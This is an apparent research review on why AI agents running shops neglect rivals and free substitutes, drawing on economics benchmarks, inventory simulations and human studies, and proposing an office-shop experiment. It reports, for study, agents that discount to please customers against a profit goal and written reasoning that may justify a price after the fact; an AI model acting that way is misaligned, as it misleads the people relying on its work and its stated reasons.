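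GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Anyone thinking of starting a business has the outside option of keeping the money, which in these 77 hours would have beaten all fifteen businesses. According to a Chinese summary, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributes Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to data, though an agent that had studied its competitors and found no room for a newcomer would have reached the same conclusion. Astra also turned customers away because it read the 24-hour rule too literally, which is unrelated to competition.

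In a separate test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and almost all chose to sleep for most of that time. An agent's inactivity is therefore poor evidence that it has assessed its market.

By contrast, the earlier GPT-6 Astra earns about $15,500 in a simulated year. But customers in the simulation walk up to the machine without any advertising. The simulated agent also has a year to correct its mistakes, and few human businesses make a profit in their first three days.

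The short trial also gave the agents little chance to learn from their own sales. Fable's sales and purchase rate imply about 650 clicks, or 130 per business. If a lower price had raised the share of visitors who bought something from 1.7% to 2.5%, each business would have received about one more order, which could easily happen by chance. An agent would have had to look at a competitor's website to find out within 77 hours that the competitor was cheaper.

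## Why an agent misses an alternative: written tests, reasoning records and human comparisons

An agent can fail to account for a rival or a free substitute for at least five reasons. It may not understand how alternatives affect demand, or it may never look for them. It may find one but lose track of it, or remember it but not use it when setting a price. It may also have another aim, such as pleasing a customer. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better memory won't help an agent that never looks for alternatives.

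### Does the model understand substitutes?

In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) divided ordinary microeconomics into 58 skills, such as telling substitutes from complements (goods that people use together). They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on up to 35 of these skills. One question gives a formula for how many textbooks Sophie would buy at each price. The model has to work out her consumer surplus, which is how much more the books are worth to her than she pays. In another, a wallet maker knows the probabilities of three possible prices for tomorrow and has to decide how much more capital to invest.

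GPT-4o answered the wallet question correctly by calculating John's profit for each of the four options and picking the highest. When the researchers hid the options while the model reasoned, its accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely better than guessing. Models also tended to solve a more familiar problem than the one they were asked. A pricing agent might similarly calculate the best price for a seller with no rivals, because that is the standard textbook case.

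Some errors came from not recognising which calculation a question needed. On questions about total demand, models often did not multiply one customer's purchases by the number of customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the right answer had six digits instead of five, probably because the larger number prompted it to multiply.

These scores no longer describe current models. Even then, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did well on all 13 skills it attempted, including profit maximisation, where the other models scored close to chance. The questions also cover only markets where no single seller can affect the price, so they don't test whether a model can predict a rival's response.

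*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on tasks that require learning by trial and error. In the pricing task, an agent sets prices for 100 periods and sees only its own sales and profit. Customers can switch between its products or choose an outside option, but the agent isn't told how attractive that option is. Customers' sensitivity to price changes over time in a regular pattern. The score is the agent's profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the highest possible profit.

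| Model | Released | One product | Ten products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 76.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 85.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 88.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 96.8 | 71.9 |

Across the eight models in the study, scores with ten products were about 18 points higher for each year later that a model was released. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, largely because it detected the pattern in demand and adjusted its prices in advance.

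In another task, the agent buys equipment on a fixed budget. Only products in the same category are substitutes for each other. For example, if one desk of brand A is as useful as three of brand B, the agent should buy whichever gives more for the money, but no number of desks makes up for having no chairs. The agent must learn each product's usefulness from the results of its earlier plans. With 100 products, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's best plans achieved 99.6% of the possible benefit, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5's and 9.0% for GPT-4o's.

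Recent models' mistakes therefore probably don't come from gaps in basic economics. Even GPT-4 had learned by early 2024 that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. But an agent can do well in the *EconEvals* pricing task by tracking its own sales, without considering what its lost customers did instead. The same is true of *LemonadeBench* (2026), which simulates a single lemonade stand for 30 days, though competing stands are planned for a later version.

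### Looking for alternatives

Agents often stop looking once they have found something acceptable. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with different average payoffs and 50 chances to press one. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty. It mostly pressed the best button it had found so far.

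When the researchers made the model try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB learning algorithm, so it could use the information but didn't gather enough of it on its own. If a shop agent has the same fault, requiring it to check three nearby prices before setting its own might help more than giving it advice about competition.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and later models explore more. In the equipment task of *EconEvals*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried a larger share of new plans than OpenAI's earlier o3-mini and o4-mini. But the share had no clear relationship with the score, so models that tried more new plans didn't necessarily choose better ones.

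Finding a free fridge is also harder than trying a new button, because nobody gives the agent a list that includes the fridge. Even with a list, a recent model can stop searching too soon. When a shopping site promoted inferior products on the first of 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol never went past that page.

### Losing track of a fact

An agent can lose track of a fact when the text containing it falls outside the context window, but it can also keep track of a fact less well while the text is still there. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models playing simple games. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions. Its opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from the opponent's past choices.

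The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the numbers inside the model as it finished reading the prompt. They call the probe's estimate the model's "internal belief". These beliefs gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds. They also drifted further from correct probabilistic reasoning as the game went on, although the prompt was short and contained the complete history.

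A shop agent with this bias might give too little weight to a customer's remark about a competitor if it came in the middle of many other messages. Repeating the remark just before each pricing decision might then help more than a larger context window. Both ideas are tentative, because the models were much smaller than the best current ones and the games were not about prices.

### Correct beliefs and poor decisions

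Researchers call the failure to act on a correct belief the *knowing-doing gap*. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested for it with short stories in which one person lacks some information. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may correctly say that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that the shopper will put it back. The leading models of 2024 were much better at inferring what a person knew than at using this to predict or judge what the person did. A model acting as a seller with this weakness might know that its customers have seen a lower price elsewhere and still expect them to buy from it.

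Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between identifying the right choice and making it. They told Gemma 2 27B to calculate a score for each button, which was its average payoff so far plus a bonus if the model had rarely tried it, and then to press the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the right one 21% of the time. Its failure to act on its own answer was therefore largely a tendency to avoid untried options.

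Newer models that reason before they answer can do much better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks they could complete only with an external tool. It compared how often a model recognised that it needed the tool but didn't use it with how often it used the tool without recognising the need. The difference was about 43 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2 points for its reasoning version.

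But running a business takes more than recognising a problem. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six things could go wrong that the agent couldn't see directly, such as a blocked port, a failing supplier or a shift in demand. Each week, the agent saw indirect signs of trouble, explained its decision in writing and placed an order. Shipping a unit by sea cost $4 and took three weeks, shipping it by air cost $15, and each sale lost for lack of stock cost $20.

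Another language model checked whether the explanations named the real problems. The researchers then compared the agent's total costs with those of two programs. The first, which had a skill score of 0, ignored every warning sign and always ordered up to a fixed level. The second, which had a score of 1, calculated the probability of each problem from the same signs the agent saw.

| Model | Problems named | Skill score | Ran out of stock, problem named | Ran out of stock, problem not named |
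|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The last two columns show the share of problem weeks, meaning weeks with a real problem, when the agent ran out of stock. All four models noticed nearly the same share of problems, yet two of them did worse than the program that noticed none. Agents ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem, but severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to exhaust the stock, so this doesn't mean that noticing them did harm.

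Some agents ordered too little after a disruption and others ordered too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that a port was blocked but stopped ordering because it already had 104 units on the way. Those units were stuck behind the same port, and the agent ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. It was still incurring costs from that order after the canal reopened.

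Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents mainly failed to act on what they knew, but some of the gap between the agents and the better program may come from misjudging how long a problem would last or how much it would cost. The program knew the exact probability that each problem would continue, while the agents had only a general description. A shop agent could similarly write that staff can get free cola and still badly overestimate how many will pay for it.

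A small gap between knowing and acting can also mean that a model acts too readily. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. Models often listed the right treatment but then asked for more information instead of choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a gap of only 3.1% because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. A seller that cut its price whenever anyone mentioned a competitor would also have a small gap, but it would lose money whenever the competitor was irrelevant.

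*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, and that a separate program can run the algorithm instead. For example, a shop agent could write a rule that caps each price at the cheapest alternative plus a small amount for convenience. The checkout software could enforce that rule, but the agent would still have to find the alternatives.

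### Another aim

An agent that understands its market can still seem to ignore it if it is pursuing a goal other than profit. For example, Anthropic suspected that its first shop agent gave discounts to be helpful.

Testing for this means measuring ability and inclination separately. *EconEvals* does so with "litmus tests", which give a model two conflicting goals and measure which it favours. It also checks that the model chooses consistently and performs well on a similar task with only one goal. In one test, models chose between money now and more money later. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied an interest rate of 24.8% for waiting a month, and GPT-5's implied 5.4%. Both models are capable and chose consistently, so they probably differ in inclination.

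An agent that passes over a cheaper option may have seen it and preferred another brand. *PriceBench* (2026) uses bookings by 28 models to estimate how strongly each responds to price and which brands it prefers.

A single clear goal makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 had such a goal and no real customers to please, so its "premium positioning" more likely came from misreading the market.

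### What written reasoning can show

An agent may have information about a rival that its reasoning never mentions. Sobotka and colleagues studied games with hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. They asked each model about these facts directly, and also used a probe to recover them from inside the model. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers. This shows that the information was in the model, but not that the model used it.

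The models used their internal beliefs poorly. Choosing the best action given those beliefs would have improved their results in about 95% of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt influenced the models' choices more strongly, but didn't consistently earn them more. Adding a sentence about a competitor to the prompt might therefore change an agent's price without improving it.

A mention of a rival is also weak evidence that the rival affected the decision. Agents can write about a rival out of habit, or to justify a price they would have set anyway. Written reasoning does have some influence on what models do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the reasoning from a different decision, and the models' next moves tended to follow it. But the models were navigating simple grids, where a move may follow more directly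 from the reasoning than a price does. In the GPT-4 pricing experiments, replacing an agent's plans changed its price by only 4 cents.

Written reasoning is more useful when an experiment can confirm it. GPT-4o's answers to the wallet question showed it trying each option in turn. Raman and colleagues then hid the options, and its accuracy fell, as one would expect if it had been relying on them. An investigator could check a shop agent the same way. If the agent writes that it is charging $2.14 because a rival charges $2.15, the investigator could change the rival's price to $1.95 and see whether the agent's price changes, as it should if the stated reason is true.

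The pricing and shopping experiments don't isolate the effect of adding one sentence about a competitor. GPT-4's undercutting prompt also encouraged risk-taking, and the program that helped GPT-5.6 Sol shop added two steps at once. Hiding the rival's prices from Gemini 3 Flash was a more controlled change, but a test of competitor neglect would need to vary whether agents know that a competitor exists.

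### How people treat competitors

People also neglect their competitors, even when their own money is at stake. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market where their earnings depended on their rank among the entrants. Rank was random in some rounds and depended on skill in others. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, entrants together earned an average of $16.87 per round when rank was random and lost an average of $1.56 when it depended on skill. They made a profit in 77% of the random rounds but only 40% of the skill rounds.

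Too many people entered when they could rely on their own skill. They may have overestimated themselves, or forgotten that other entrants would also be confident. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, found evidence of the second mistake. They studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a company but hadn't, and participants in an experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

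People with experience in a real market can still overlook competitors. *eBay's Crowded Evenings* (Simonsohn, 2010) examined what time of day 14,973 eBay auctions ended. Sellers crowded into the hours when most people were bidding, although auctions that ended then were less likely to sell and fetched lower prices. The pattern was stronger among sellers who had probably chosen the time on purpose. They seem to have considered when buyers would be online, but not how many other sellers would choose the same hours.

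An agent that considers its customers but overlooks its rivals is therefore making a common human mistake. But these studies are about entering a market, where the rivals are many unknown sellers, who are much easier to overlook than a free fridge in the next room. Most human shopkeepers would probably notice the fridge, partly because they would see it when they walked past. A fair comparison would give people only the messages and sales figures that the agent receives, and ask them to set the prices.

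### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could distinguish most of these explanations. An agent would run a simulated office shop for 30 days, selling cola and nine other products. The experimenter would run the shop in four versions:

1. There is no free cola.
2. On day 5, the office installs a fridge that is always full of free cola. Nobody mentions it, but any customer will tell the agent about it if asked where else people get drinks.
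3. The office installs the same fridge, and a customer mentions it once that morning.
4. The customer also says that almost nobody will now pay for cola.

The agent would decide later that morning what to order, before its cola sales had time to fall. If it decided after they fell, it could drop cola just because it wasn't selling, without knowing why. In the second version, falling sales would prompt the agent to ask why.

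Assume that all customers like the free cola just as much, so the right response is to stop ordering cola. The table shows what an agent with only one fault would do:

| Agent's fault | Fridge not mentioned | Fridge mentioned once | Effect also mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks, then stops ordering | Stops ordering | Stops ordering |
| Never looks | Keeps ordering | Stops ordering | Stops ordering |
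| Loses track of facts | Asks, stops, later reorders | Stops, later reorders | Stops, later reorders |
| Lacks the economics | Asks, but keeps ordering | Keeps ordering | Stops ordering |
| Doesn't act on what it knows | Asks, but keeps ordering | Keeps ordering | Keeps ordering |
| Wants to please customers | Asks, but keeps ordering | Keeps ordering | Keeps ordering |

A month is long enough to test the agent's memory. If the agent writes as much as those in Vending-Bench 2, the customer's remark will fall outside its context window within half a simulated day, and the agent will then have to rely on its notes.

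The last two faults look the same in the table, so telling them apart takes another test. The experimenter could repeat the third version with orders that arrive as a plain list instead of friendly messages, and tell the agent that only profit counts. If the agent then stops ordering cola, it was probably keeping it to please customers, but if it continues, it probably has trouble acting on what it knows. To check that it does know, the experimenter could save a copy of the agent just after the remark and ask the copy to predict next week's cola sales. Asking a copy avoids reminding the original agent about the fridge.

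A final version would check for overreaction. The customer would mention a new fridge that contains only milk, and the agent should keep selling cola.

With 16 runs of each version, the experimenter would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 70% in the share of agents that stop ordering cola. The four main versions and the milk version would take 80 runs. At the price of running Claude Opus 5.5 in Vending-Bench 2, each 30-day run would cost about $39, and all 80 about $3,100.
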